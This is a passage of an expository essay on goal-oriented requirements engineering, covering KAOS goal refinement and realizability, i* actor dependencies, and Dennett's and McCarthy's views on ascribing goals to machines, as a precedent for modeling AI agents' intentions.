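# Goal-oriented and agent-oriented requirements engineering as a precedent for modeling AI intentions

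## Requirements, goals and the question of machine intentions

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system is for and what each part must do to serve that purpose. In *Requirements Engineering in the Year 00* (2000), Axel van Lamsweerde describes the work as identifying the goals a system should achieve, turning them into services and constraints, and assigning responsibility for these to people, devices and software. To show why this work matters, he cites a survey of more than 8,000 projects at 350 US companies, in which a third of the projects were never completed and half succeeded only in part. About half of the causes that managers gave concerned poor requirements.

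Since the late 1980s, researchers in requirements engineering have modeled systems as sets of agents with goals. Their best-known methods are KAOS, which breaks goals down formally until each can be assigned to a single component; i*, which maps who depends on whom; and Tropos, which extends i* models into program design. An engineer using such a method may write that a thermostat "is responsible for" keeping a room at 20 degrees, or that a scheduling program is responsible for finding a date. The engineer can then design the system from that statement without having to decide whether a thermostat wants anything.

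The practice works well enough that few engineers worry about it. It deserves a closer look now because computer scientists use much the same words for a rather different kind of system. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes AI agents from ordinary computation with the line "A process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal."

### The machine and its environment

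Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed a widely used account of requirements in the 1990s. They separate the machine, which is the hardware and software to be built, from the environment, which is the part of the real world that the machine should improve. A requirement concerns only the environment. In a summary of their 1997 paper, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, Zave writes that the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing."

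Statements about the environment come in two grammatical moods. Some are indicative: they describe what is true whatever the machine does, as when a physical law holds. These are domain properties. Others are optative, and express what somebody wishes to be true. Engineers can negotiate or weaken a wish, or look for an alternative to it. They can do none of this with a physical law. A specification is also a wish, but a restricted one, about the machine's behavior at the point where it meets the world. The three fit together in a formula:

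D, S ⊨ R

Here D stands for the domain properties, S for the specification and R for the requirements. The symbol ⊨ means that R is true in every case where D and S are both true. D and S must also be consistent with each other, since anything follows from a contradiction.

In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) work through the case of a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The owners want nobody to enter without paying, so the number of entries, e, must never exceed the number of coins, c. This requirement cannot serve as a specification, because the controlling computer can detect when a coin is inserted or the barrier is pushed, but it cannot detect entries or make anyone pay. It can lock the barrier, and nobody can push a locked barrier. A visitor must also push the barrier before each entry, so e never exceeds the number of pushes, p. One workable specification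 is therefore to keep the barrier locked whenever p equals c. The program then ensures that p ≤ c and the mechanism ensures that e ≤ p, so e ≤ c, as the owners required.

An argument of this form is unreliable if its domain assumptions, D, are false. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde gives the example of an automatic handbrake that should release when the driver wants to start. No sensor can detect that intention, so the controller relies on motor speed. A driver who wants to start presses the accelerator, which raises the motor speed, and the controller releases the brake when a sensor reports the rise. But switching on the air conditioning also raises the motor speed, so the brake could release when the driver meant to stay put, even though the program met its specification. Van Lamsweerde also cites a more serious case from Jackson, the accident of an Airbus A320 landing in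 the rain at Warsaw. The plane's braking logic may have relied on the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway, which is false when the tires aquaplane.

The specification S describes behavior at an interface, and how the machine produces that behavior makes no difference to the argument. A relay, a program or a clerk with a list of instructions could satisfy the same S. This is a large part of the reason engineers can talk about goals without having to decide whether the machine has intentions.

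### Goals, agents and a meeting to arrange

*Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde, 2001) defines a goal as an objective that the system should achieve, where "system" includes people and devices as well as software. A goal therefore states a condition that someone wants to be true, and achieving it may take several parties. In KAOS, an agent is an active component (a human, a device or software) that has a choice of behavior. Choice here means only that the component could behave in more than one way, so that giving it a responsibility rules out some of those behaviors.

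The field's stock example is a program that schedules meetings. An initiator wants to hold a meeting, the participants rule out some dates and prefer others, and the program has to find a time and place. Van Lamsweerde wrote the case up as *The Meeting Scheduler System*, and he and three colleagues published it in a 1997 collection of test problems. The organizers of a workshop on software specification offered it to everyone submitting papers. Banihashemi and Lespérance (2026) still use it, in work where people and rule-based programs delegate subgoals to language models.

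The initiator's goal might be to hold the meeting with everyone she invited. Engineers refine a goal by breaking it into subgoals. In an AND-refinement, meeting all the subgoals is enough to meet the parent goal. In this example, the subgoals are that the scheduler has each participant's constraints, it picks a date that respects them, the participants learn the date, and they turn up. An OR-refinement lists alternative ways to meet a goal. The scheduler might get the constraints by writing to each participant or by reading their electronic calendars. This choice also determines how much of the work the software takes over from people.

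Engineers refine goals until a single agent can take on each subgoal. The program is responsible for picking the date, and KAOS calls a goal assigned to a single software component a requirement, a narrower use of the word than Jackson and Zave's. The participants are responsible for turning up. No program can enforce this, so it is an expectation, which the engineers assume people will meet. Some goals, called softgoals, have no sharp test. For example, the participants would like to spend little effort on arranging the meeting, and a design can do this better or worse but never conclusively satisfy the goal.

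In KAOS, saying that the program "is responsible for" picking a suitable date means that this agent performs its operations only under the conditions that the goal prescribes. The scheduler may announce a date only if no participant has ruled it out. A tester can check this from the program's inputs and outputs.

The i* method uses a broader notion, the actor, which is a person, organization or system that the modeler treats as having its own goals and depending on others to reach them. The initiator depends on the participants to attend, and they depend on her, or on her software, for a date they can make. Still, something counts as an actor mostly because of its place among these dependencies. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) presents an i* model of an AI agent system whose actors are the user, the agent system, the operator, the provider of the language model and the providers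 of tools such as web search. The language-model provider is included because the agent system depends on it for reasoning.

### Explaining a machine by its goals

Philosophers had meanwhile been asking when it makes sense to explain a thing's behavior by what it believes and wants. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, answered by comparing three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one uses its material makeup and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, one ignores the materials and assumes the thing will behave as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The design stance works only for designed behavior, which is an important limit for engineering. One would need the physical stance to predict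 what the clock would do if pumped full of liquid helium.

Someone taking the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its position in the world, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. This is often the only practical way to predict a chess computer's moves. Most positions allow a great many legal moves, but a player who wants to win would consider perhaps half a dozen of them.

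Dennett considers the objection that the intentional stance works on anything. His example is the lectern in his lecture room, which one could describe as believing that it stands at the center of the civilized world and wanting to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but Dennett rejects it because it adds no predictive power, since everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs to fit. The thermostat is a less clear case. Dennett is willing to say that it turns off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough, but he concedes that an engineer can understand a simple thermostat completely without attributing beliefs to it. He does not conclude that beliefs and desires exist only in the observer's mind. Anyone can choose whether to adopt the stance, but he holds that whether it would succeed is an objective fact about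 the thing being described.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, requires more than predictive success for attributing a goal. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and no single mechanism covers all of those cases and nothing else. Saying that the animal wants food identifies a pattern that a physiological description would miss. In a thermostat, one simple mechanism covers every case in which it "wants" warmth, so saying that it wants warmth adds nothing. This test seems better for engineering purposes because it is stricter and an engineer can apply it by looking inside the device.

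Two years before Dennett's essay, the AI researcher John McCarthy defended the same way of talking from the programmer's side. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argues that ascribing a belief or a want to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. For a thermostat, such ascriptions are legitimate but barely useful. McCarthy allows it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK, but he admits that nobody needs these ascriptions to study thermostats.

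Describing machines in mental terms is more useful for larger systems. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* includes a story about the heating in McCarthy's own house, where the upstairs was too hot. The mental vocabulary produced a short list of faults to check: the upstairs thermostat might wrongly believe that it was cold there, the furnace thermostat might wrongly believe that the water was cold, or a controller might have "tried" to shut off the hot water and failed. The controller had failed because a valve was stuck. McCarthy makes the same point about time-sharing systems, which divided one large computer among many users. When such a system refused to run somebody's job, a programmer who had not written the system could ask whether it "believed" that the user had used up his quota, and could test the idea with little knowledge of the code.

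McCarthy argues that ascribing beliefs and goals to a program works partly because they are likely to be close to the structure its designer had in mind. He also holds that ascription is most useful when a thing's structure is very incompletely known. When a machine's structure is obscure because nobody designed its inner workings in detail, the second point still applies, but the first doesn't, because there is no detailed design for the ascribed beliefs and goals to match.

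### Prescription and explanation

Jackson and Zave point out that "entries never exceed coins" expresses a wish until a working turnstile is installed at the gate, after which the same words describe what happens there. A goal in a model can similarly go from prescribing behavior to explaining it. The engineer writes "the scheduler announces only dates that everyone can make" to specify what the program must do. When a user later asks why it skipped Thursday, much the same sentence serves as an explanation.

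Using a goal as a prescription and using it as an explanation lead to different conclusions when the scheduler announces a date that a participant had ruled out. As a prescription, the goal still holds and the program needs repair, but as an explanation of the program's behavior, the goal now has some evidence against it. The program may simply pick the earliest date with a free room, which until then had happened to suit everybody. One bad date need not refute the original explanation, since Dennett allows that no agent is perfectly rational, but every further failure favors the rival one.

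With a hand-written scheduler, someone can resolve the doubt by reading the code. The goal prescribed for such a program usually also explains its behavior, because a programmer read the goal and wrote instructions to satisfy it. Training on data weakens that link. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply D, S ⊨ R to systems built with machine learning and observe that the specification S is often underspecified because the behavior comes from data. Engineers can still assign a goal to a trained component, but they can't explain its behavior by pointing to instructions they wrote.

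We need to distinguish a component's assigned goal from its acquired goal. The assigned goal is the one engineers give the component in a model, while the acquired goal is the one that best explains how a trained component behaves, whether or not anybody assigned it. Researchers devised KAOS, i* and Tropos to handle assigned goals. If these methods did that well, that shows people can divide up, specify and check work in terms of goals. Their success would support claims about acquired goals only to the extent that the same methods also help someone find out what a component is doing when nobody has written that down.

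## KAOS and the assignment of goals to components (1987–2002)

Safe air travel depends on a pilot, an autopilot, onboard collision-avoidance software and a ground tracking system, and none of these could guarantee it alone. Martin Feather studied such systems, called composite systems, in *Language Support for the Specification and Development of Composite Systems* (1987). He treated the parts as agents that each have some choice of behavior. Engineers can then divide a property of the whole system into duties for its agents. If they divide it well, the property will hold whenever every agent does its duty.

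Dardenne, Fickas and van Lamsweerde (1991), in *Goal-directed concept acquisition in requirements elicitation*, proposed that engineers work out which duties they need by starting from the system's goals. They noted that analysts have to think about goals, agents and responsibilities, even though the final formal specification usually leaves these concepts out. They developed the approach in *Goal-Directed Requirements Acquisition* (1993), which later KAOS papers cite for the framework.

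### From goals to operations

A KAOS description consists of four linked models, which cover goals, objects, agents and operations. *Deriving Operational Software Specifications from System Goals* (Letier and van Lamsweerde, 2002) illustrates them with the control system for a pump that keeps a mine from flooding.

Engineers begin with the goals. The mine should never flood, so the pump should be on whenever the water is too high. This second goal has three subgoals: high water raises a flag in the controller, the controller turns on the pump's switch when the flag is up, and the motor runs when the switch is on. The object model then defines whatever the goals mention. Here it includes a mine with a water level, a pump with a motor, and a relationship linking each mine to at most one pump. It also includes the domain properties of these objects.

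In the agent model, engineers record which agent is responsible for each of the lowest subgoals. The pump controller can be assigned the second subgoal, since it can read the flag and set the switch. The operation model covers what the software can do, here turning the switch on or off, and the conditions under which it may or must do so. Engineers can do much of this with diagrams and ordinary sentences, but KAOS also has an optional formal language for all four models.

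### Goals as formulas

Formally, a KAOS goal defines a set of allowed histories. A history is a sequence of states over time, and a state gives a value to every attribute and relationship in the object model. KAOS describes histories in a temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not".

In the formulas below, C is a current condition, T is a target condition and N is a condition that may arise later. ¬T means that T is false. ◇T means that T is true now or at some later time, and ◇≤d T adds a deadline, d. T W N, read "T unless N", means that T stays true until N becomes true, or forever if N never does. C ⇒ T is short for □(C → T), where → is the ordinary "if ... then" and □ means "always", so the rule applies at every moment, not only at the start.

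| Pattern | Formula | Example from the meeting scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve | C ⇒ ◇T, or C ⇒ ◇≤d T | If someone is invited, they eventually attend. |
| Cease | C ⇒ ◇¬T, or C ⇒ ◇≤d ¬T | If the initiator cancels, the room booking ends within an hour. |
| Maintain | C ⇒ T, or C ⇒ T W N | Once a meeting has a date, it keeps that date unless the initiator cancels. |
| Avoid | C ⇒ ¬T, or C ⇒ ¬T W N | If a participant has ruled out a date, the program does not announce it unless the participant relents. |

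The four verbs express only two logical patterns, because Cease is Achieve with a negated target and Avoid is Maintain with a negated target. Having four verbs is mainly a convenience for people who prefer not to read the formulas.

Achieve and Maintain goals can fail in different ways. The program breaks a Maintain goal at a particular moment, such as when it announces a date that someone had ruled out. An Achieve goal without a deadline has no such moment, because the participant might still turn up tomorrow, however long the initiator has waited.

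### Why the subgoals are enough

When engineers write a refinement formally, they must prove that the subgoals, together with any domain properties they rely on, entail the parent goal. *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration* (Darimont and van Lamsweerde, 1996) supplies general patterns so that engineers don't have to prove each refinement from scratch. Each pattern needs only one proof, and engineers then fill in their own conditions.

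The milestone pattern is among the simplest. The parent is an Achieve goal, P ⇒ ◇T. The engineer picks an intermediate condition, M, and replaces the parent with two subgoals:

P ⇒ ◇M

M ⇒ ◇T

These subgoals entail the parent goal. If both hold in a history and P is true at some moment t, then by the first subgoal M is true at some moment t′ no earlier than t. The second subgoal applies at every moment, including t′, so T is true at some moment t″ no earlier than t′, and therefore no earlier than t. The same argument works for every moment at which P is true, as the parent goal requires. The proof needs the double arrow because an ordinary "if" in the second subgoal would apply only to the first moment of the history, and t′ may be later.

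For the meeting, P could be that someone is invited and T that they attend. A natural milestone is that they have received a notice from the program with a date they can make. The deadlines add up, so if the notice arrives within f days of the invitation and the person attends within g days of the notice, they attend within f + g days of the invitation.

The subgoals together entail the parent goal, but not the reverse. A participant might hear the date from a colleague and turn up without receiving a notice, which satisfies the parent goal but not the first subgoal. Engineers who choose a milestone commit themselves to one way of reaching the parent goal, so a component can violate its subgoal while the system as a whole still achieves that goal.

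### Which agents can take on a goal

Before assigning a subgoal to an agent, engineers need to know whether the agent can meet it. Letier and van Lamsweerde observed in *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration* (2002) that nobody had studied this question for goals, and they gave a precise answer.

Their definition of an agent has three parts. The first is an interface, which consists of the variables the agent monitors and those it controls. Many agents can monitor a variable but only one may control it, so two agents never interfere by setting the same variable. The second is a transition system, which specifies the values the agent's controlled variables may have at the start and the values they may have next after every possible sequence of past states of the interface variables. Often several values are allowed, which leaves the agent a choice of behavior in the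 KAOS sense. The third is the list of goals for which the agent is responsible.

Let RUN(ag) be the set of histories that an agent's transition system can generate, and HIST(G) the set of histories that a goal allows. If the agent is responsible for the goal, then:

RUN(ag) ⊆ HIST(G)

In words, everything the agent might do is something that the goal allows. The condition for assigning the goal in the first place is stricter. A goal is realizable by an agent if there is some transition system, using only what that agent monitors and controls, for which:

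RUN(ag) = HIST(G)

The equals sign matters for cases such as a pump controller that can't observe the water level. Suppose an engineer wants it to set the switch to "on" whenever the water is high. The controller could guarantee this by always leaving the pump on, but that would rule out the histories in which the pump is off while the water is low, which the goal allows. Under the stricter definition, the controller is therefore not a candidate for this goal. The same applies to a scheduler that has no access to anyone's constraints, which could avoid announcing an unsuitable date by never announcing any date.

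However, realizability concerns what an agent could do, and the transition system that engineers build may be more restrictive than any one goal requires. It usually has to be, because most agents must meet several goals at once. A scheduler that can read everybody's constraints but never announces a date therefore satisfies its Avoid goal. To rule this out, the engineers have to add an Achieve goal with a deadline.

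Checking every possible transition system would be infeasible. Letier and van Lamsweerde prove that a goal is unrealizable by an agent if and only if at least one of five conditions holds, most of which an engineer can check by reading the formula. For each condition, they offer tactics, which are standard ways of refining the goal or changing the agents to remove the problem.

| Problem | Example | Some tactics |
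|---|---|---|
| Lack of monitorability: the goal mentions something the agent can't observe. | An ambulance dispatch program can't see where an incident is. | Give the agent a new input, or use a record of the thing and add a goal that the record be accurate. |
| Lack of controllability: the goal constrains something the agent can't set. | The program can't make an ambulance set off. | Give the agent a new output, or split the goal at a milestone that the agent does control. |
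| Reference to the future: what the agent must do now depends on what happens later. | A gate should be open if no train will be in the crossing for the next d minutes. | Act on a present sign of the future event, or weaken the goal's timing. |
| External unachievability: circumstances beyond the agent's control can make the goal impossible. | No ambulance is free near the incident. | Make an exception for those circumstances, or add a goal that prevents them. |
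| Unbounded achievement: the agent could put the goal off forever without ever breaking it. | An alarm must sound "eventually" after a patient's pulse becomes critical. | Add a deadline, or require the result in the next state. |

A goal can refer to the future even when it seems to concern only the present, as with the goal that a train's doors be closed whenever it is moving. An agent sets its controlled variables in response to states that have already occurred, so it can't make the doors depend on whether the train is moving at that same instant. Letier and van Lamsweerde call this a synchronization problem. One way to fix it is to make the rule for the doors refer to the previous state.

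Adding an accuracy goal is useful partly because it separates claims that are easily confused. In another version of the aircraft example, the plane should brake by reversing its engines' thrust once it is moving along the runway, but the autopilot can't observe this movement directly. One application of the tactic replaces the movement with the turning of the wheels, on the assumption, familiar from the Warsaw accident, that the two go together. The autopilot can't observe the wheels either, so a second application replaces their turning with pulses from a sensor. Now the sensor is responsible for giving pulses exactly when the wheels turn, and the autopilot is responsible for enabling reverse thrust when it gets pulses. If the plane aquaplanes, the sensor and autopilot can both do their jobs perfectly and the plane still might not slow down. No agent is responsible for the assumption about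 the wheels. The refinement doesn't show that this assumption is false, but it lists the assumption separately, so somebody can question it.

Letier and van Lamsweerde also tried their tactics on a larger case, the London Ambulance Service's dispatch system, which had been the subject of an official inquiry in 1993. The service should respond to every urgent call within three minutes by sending an available ambulance that can reach the scene within 11 minutes. The dispatch program can't be responsible for this goal, for three of the five reasons: it can't observe incidents or ambulances, it can't make ambulances move, and sometimes there are none nearby. The repairs add a form on which a control assistant records the incident, an order allocating an ambulance, and a record of each ambulance's location and availability. They also add a goal that a free ambulance always be within 11 minutes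 of every location. The program then only has to allocate a suitable ambulance using the forms and records. The crews, a radio operator or a terminal in the vehicle, among others, could keep the ambulance records accurate, and each choice gives a different system.

The list of five problems is complete, but the list of tactics is not. Letier and van Lamsweerde collected the tactics from published specifications and several industrial case studies. They report that the tactics let them build large goal models "significantly faster than before", both for the ambulance service and for BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's commuter railway. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because they were using their own method and give no timings. They also acknowledge that the tactics generate alternative designs but don't help choose among them.

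### Getting everyone to the meeting

The meeting scheduler shows how small a part of a goal may be left for the software. The initiator wants every invited participant to attend:

Invited(p, m) ⇒ ◇ Attends(p, m)

Here p is any person and m any meeting. The program can't be made responsible for this goal because it lacks control: it controls the messages it sends, but people decide whether to attend. The milestone pattern splits the goal in two. The second half, that a person who has received a suitable date then attends, can be assigned to the participants as an expectation, since they can read their messages and control whether they attend. "Eventually" sets no deadline, which is a problem even for the participants, but the date of the meeting provides one.

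The program can't take on the first half either, that each person receives a date they can make, although this sounds more like a job for software. One reason is that the program can't observe which dates people can make. It needs a record of each participant's constraints, along with an accuracy goal that the record match the facts. The participants can be responsible for accuracy, since they know their own plans and control what they enter. They can't update the record the instant a plan changes, so the engineers would use a variant of the accuracy goal that allows a delay of, say, one day. If the program reads people's electronic calendars instead of writing to them, the participants have to keep their calendars current.

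Control is also still a problem, because the program sends notices but can't ensure that they arrive. Engineers handle this with an actuation goal, the output-side counterpart of an accuracy goal. Here the goal is that every notice sent should arrive within an hour, and the mail service is responsible for it.

Then there may be no date that suits everyone. The engineers could add a goal to prevent this, such as limiting how many dates each person may rule out. Letier and van Lamsweerde recommend prevention for safety goals when the bad case is intolerable, as with the ambulances. A meeting is rarely that important, so it makes more sense to weaken the program's goal to cover only cases where a common date exists. But the weaker subgoal no longer entails that everybody attends, so someone has to get the initiator to accept a weaker parent goal as well.

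Finally, the program could still postpone its announcement forever, so the engineers set a deadline of one day. Four goals remain, each with an agent that can meet it.

| Goal | Responsible agent | Status in KAOS |
|---|---|---|
| Each invited person enters their constraints within three days and keeps them accurate to within one day. | Participant | Expectation |
| Once all the constraints are in, if some date fits them all, the program sends such a date to everyone within one day. | Scheduling program | Requirement |
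| Every notice sent arrives within an hour. | Mail service | Expectation |
| A person who has received a date they can make attends on that date. | Participant | Expectation |

Only one of the four in the table is assigned to the program. If the initiator complains that people missed her meeting, any of the four could be the cause, and in three of those cases a better program would make no difference.

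Trying to prove the entailment exposes a remaining gap in the argument. A participant's plans might change the day before the program sends its notice, when the record is out of date but within its permitted delay. The program would then send a date that the participant can no longer make. Plans might also change after the notice arrives. In both cases somebody is absent even though all four agents have done what the table requires. The engineers must either assume that plans stay fixed once people have entered them, which is plainly false in most offices, or weaken the parent goal again. KAOS has a separate technique, obstacle analysis, for finding such conditions systematically.

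### Permissions and obligations

Engineers still have to turn a requirement such as the program's into something that a programmer can build, a step called operationalization in KAOS. They first describe each operation by its domain conditions, which define what performing the operation means. For the mine pump, the operation of switching on starts with the switch not on and ends with it on. Engineers then add required conditions, which determine when the controller should perform the operation, and link each condition to the goal it serves.

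KAOS has three kinds of required condition. A required precondition is a permission, so the agent may perform the operation only when the condition is true. A required trigger condition is an obligation, so the agent must perform the operation as soon as the condition becomes true, provided the domain precondition is also true. A required postcondition adds a further requirement on the operation's result.

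The pump controller's goal is that if the high-water flag is up, the switch is on in the next state:

HighWaterFlag = On ⇒ ○ PumpSwitch = On

The circle, ○, means "in the next state". Letier and van Lamsweerde need two conditions to meet this goal. The raised flag triggers switching on, and switching off is permitted only when the flag is not up. Suppose the flag is up. If the switch is off, the trigger requires the controller to turn it on. If the switch is already on, the controller may not turn it off, and it stays on because no other operation affects it. Either way, the switch is on in the next state. With the trigger alone, the controller could turn the pump off during a flood and turn it on again a moment later.

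Letier and van Lamsweerde collected derivations like this one into patterns and proved them correct with a verification program called STeP. An engineer whose goal fits a pattern can therefore derive the conditions without doing the proof.

For the meeting scheduler, the main operation is announcing a date. Its domain conditions are that the meeting has no date beforehand and has one afterward. The rule against unsuitable dates becomes a required precondition, so the program may announce a date only if no participant's record rules it out. The one-day deadline becomes a trigger, which requires the program to announce a date if one has been available for a day and the program hasn't announced one.

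Permissions and obligations can clash. Suppose the initiator, tired of waiting, adds a goal that every meeting should have a date within five days of the invitation, come what may. The engineers give the operation a second trigger to match. On the fifth day, if no date suits everybody, the program must announce a date and may not announce any. KAOS has a consistency rule to detect this:

ReqTrig ∧ DomPre ⇒ ReqPre

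The symbol ∧ means "and". If an agent is obliged to perform an operation and the operation is possible, the agent must also have permission to perform it. When a model breaks this rule, the cause is usually a conflict between the goals from which the engineers derived the conditions. Because every condition is linked to its goal, the engineers can trace the conflict back to the initiator's impatience and the participants' constraints, and let the people concerned decide which should take priority.

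### What a goal is in KAOS

When engineers write in a KAOS model that the scheduler has the goal of sending out a suitable date, they mean only that the scheduler is assigned a formula that must be true of all its possible runs. The formula is true of some histories and false of others. An agent is defined by its variables, its transition system and its responsibilities, so the model has no place to record what the agent believes or wants, even when the agent is a person. The meeting's participants presumably have views about whether it is worth attending, but the model represents them only as agents who control their own attendance and have a duty to turn up. Critics later objected that a single goal tree for the whole system leaves out the goals of the people in it.

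A KAOS goal is therefore an obligation with a truth condition and an owner. Unlike a mental state, it can be reassigned without any change inside the agent. If the engineers assign the pump controller's goal to a human operator instead, the controller no longer has that goal.

The goals assigned to a KAOS agent also differ from human desires in that they must be realizable by that agent. People can want things they can neither observe nor influence, such as good weather on the far side of the world. If an engineer assigns an agent such a goal, the model is wrong.

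Realizability also requires only that a suitable transition system exist. Someone still has to build an agent that behaves as that system specifies. A programmer who writes the agent by hand can check the code against the permissions and obligations one at a time.

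## i* and dependencies between actors (1993–2016)

Eric Yu, then a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, thought that engineers should understand people's reasons for doing their part before writing any requirements. KAOS leaves these reasons out. He published an early version of his modeling method in 1993 and the full version in his 1995 thesis, *Modelling Strategic Relationships for Process Reengineering*.

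The thesis introduces the method with examples from American health insurance. Physicians send treatment plans to an insurance company before treating patients. An ordinary workflow diagram shows this step, but Yu wanted a diagram that also showed why they do it. The physician wants to be reimbursed, and the company wants to avoid paying for unnecessary treatment. Anyone redesigning the process needs to know this, since a design that ignores either interest will probably meet resistance.

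Yu named the method i* (pronounced "eye-star") after distributed intentionality, the idea that the goals in an organization belong to many actors, who may help, hinder or barely know one another. In *From E-R to "A-R"*, Yu and Mylopoulos (1994) call such actors intentional because they have motivations, wants and beliefs, and strategic because they judge their relationships by the opportunities and vulnerabilities these bring.

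### Who depends on whom

The first of the two i* diagrams, the Strategic Dependency model, is a network of actors. Each link joins a depender to a dependee, the actor it relies on for something, called the dependum. The four types of dependency differ mainly in who makes the decisions when a problem comes up.

| Type | Who decides | Example from meeting scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The dependee chooses how to bring the condition about. | The initiator depends on participants to attend. |
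| Task | The depender lays down how to do it, usually without saying why. | The scheduling program depends on participants to enter their dates in a set way. |
| Resource | Nobody has anything left to decide; the dependee just supplies the thing. | The initiator depends on participants for their agreement to a date. |
| Softgoal | The dependee may offer options, but the depender decides what is good enough. | The initiator wants assurance that an important participant will come. |

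Yu shows how a single car repair could involve any of the four types of dependency. A car owner who tells a repair shop to "just get it fixed" has a goal dependency. If she wants it fixed economically, she has a softgoal dependency. The shop might suggest overhauling the carburetor or merely raising the engine's idle speed, and she picks one. If she instead tells the shop to raise the idle speed, she has a task dependency and loses the benefit of the shop's advice. If neither side could do anything about a faulty car except replace it, the car would be a resource.

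A dependency also differs from a flow of goods or information, because the depender must have something to lose. A cashier may receive a customer's credit details, but if she would be no worse off without them, in i* she doesn't depend on the customer for them. A patient who can't treat himself gains the chance of a cure by relying on a physician, but he also becomes vulnerable to the physician's failure.

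How vulnerable the depender is depends on his alternatives. Yu calls a known way of getting something done a "routine". When an open dependency fails, it disrupts only part of one of the depender's routines. When a committed dependency fails, a whole routine fails. When a critical dependency fails, every routine the depender has for that purpose fails, so he also has reason to worry about the dependee's own dependencies and those further down the chain.

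Yu describes three things modelers can look for in the network that make a dependency safer: enforcement, assurance and insurance. A patient can enforce a physician's commitment to some extent, because the physician wants the patient's future business. In Yu's model, the physician can't do the same with the laboratory that runs the tests, because the laboratory needs nothing from the physician. Assurance comes from the dependee's own interests. An insurer that must approve treatment in advance has its own reason to approve quickly, since patients may get sicker and more expensive to treat while they wait, but an insurer that only pays bills afterward may prefer to pay late and keep the cash. Insurance means having a second dependee, as when a physician sends samples to two laboratories.

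Yu does not try to define these safeguards formally. He thinks it is up to the exposed actor to judge whether a safeguard is sufficient.

### Commitments that may fail

Yu did write logical rules for the dependencies themselves. Let φ be the dependum, x the depender and y the dependee. A(y, φ) means that y has the ability to achieve φ, C(y, x, φ) that y is committed to x to achieve it, and W(y, φ) that φ is workable for y, meaning roughly that y can expect to succeed. In slightly simplified form, two rules explain how x can rely on y:

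A(y, φ) ∧ C(y, x, φ) → W(y, φ)

W(y, φ) ∧ C(y, x, φ) → W(x, φ)

Under the first rule, attending the meeting is workable for a participant who knows how to get there and has promised the initiator to come. Under the second, the initiator can then treat the participant's attendance as workable in her own plans, without knowing which train the participant will take.

Either rule can fail. The first can fail because this logic counts an actor as able to achieve φ if it has some routine for that purpose, even if the routine might not succeed. In Yu's example, a claims manager hands treatment plans to a clerk and then realizes that the clerk knows too little medicine to assess them. The second rule fails when something works for the dependee but not for the depender. For example, a participant might consider joining a meeting by telephone to be attending, when the initiator needs a signature.

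For this reason, Yu treats the rules as beliefs held by the depender, who may have to justify them, rather than as axioms. He writes that a designer of artificial agents could make the first rule true by building agents that obey it, but i* describes agents in the world, "natural or artificial", and nobody can assume that these will comply. This is the sharpest difference from KAOS, where an agent responsible for a goal satisfies it by definition. In i*, the depender believes that the other agent will satisfy the goal, and that belief may be false.

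### Reasons inside an actor

The second diagram, the Strategic Rationale model, expands an actor to show why it has its dependencies. A means-ends link joins a goal to a task that would achieve it, so a goal with several such links can be achieved in several ways. Decomposition links join a task to the subgoals, smaller tasks, resources or softgoals it needs. Contribution links join a choice to a softgoal, with a plus sign if the choice makes the softgoal easier to meet and a minus sign if it makes it harder.

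Means-ends links resemble the OR-refinements of KAOS, and decomposition resembles AND-refinement. But an i* modeler needs to list only the parts of a task that matter to the choice between designs, so there is no proof that the listed parts are enough. Instead of a proof, Yu offers four questions about a routine and applies them to arranging a meeting by hand in *Towards Modelling and Reasoning Support for Early-Phase Requirements Engineering* (1997).

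The first question is whether the initiator has a routine at all. She does, because she can collect everyone's dates, find one in common and get people to agree to it. The second is whether each step is workable, and it is, since she can compare the lists of dates by hand. The third is whether the routine is viable, meaning that it meets the softgoals well enough. It is too slow and laborious to meet hers, though it may suit the participants. Finally, one can ask whether the beliefs behind these answers are justified. The belief that people will supply their dates is easier to defend if, for example, they are programmers who want their code to pass a review at the meeting.

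Yu takes the technical sense of "well enough" from the economist Herbert Simon, who used the word "satisficing" for accepting a good enough solution when the best one is out of reach or undefined. Modelers therefore look for sufficient evidence that a design satisfices a softgoal.

### The meeting with and without the program

Before anyone introduces a scheduling program, the meeting initiator depends on the participants to tell her which dates they can't make and which they prefer, to say whether they agree to the date she proposes, and to attend. She depends critically on the attendance of important participants, so she also wants to be assured of it, perhaps by a telephone call. The participants depend on her to propose a date.

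With the program in place, she has one new goal dependency. She depends on the program to schedule the meeting and doesn't care how it does so. The program depends on her to enter a range of dates, and on the participants to enter the dates when they are free. Both are task dependencies, because the program accepts the information only in a certain form. Participants who used to supply their dates however they liked now have to follow a procedure. The diagram shows this small loss of freedom, which a list of the program's functions would not show.

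As Yu points out, the initiator has a stake in people coming to the meeting and the program has none, so she still depends directly on them to attend and on important people for their assurances.

To compare the two designs, modelers can give each element a label and work out the labels of the elements that depend on it. Yu borrowed this technique from Lawrence Chung, a fellow student at Toronto, who had developed it for requirements such as speed and security. In his own diagrams, Yu mostly draws the plus and minus signs and leaves out the calculation. A common later version has four labels (satisfied, partly satisfied, partly denied and denied) and four strengths of contribution:

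| Label of the source | Make | Help | Hurt | Break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Satisfied | Partly satisfied | Partly denied | Denied |
| Partly satisfied | Partly satisfied | Partly satisfied | Partly denied | Partly denied |
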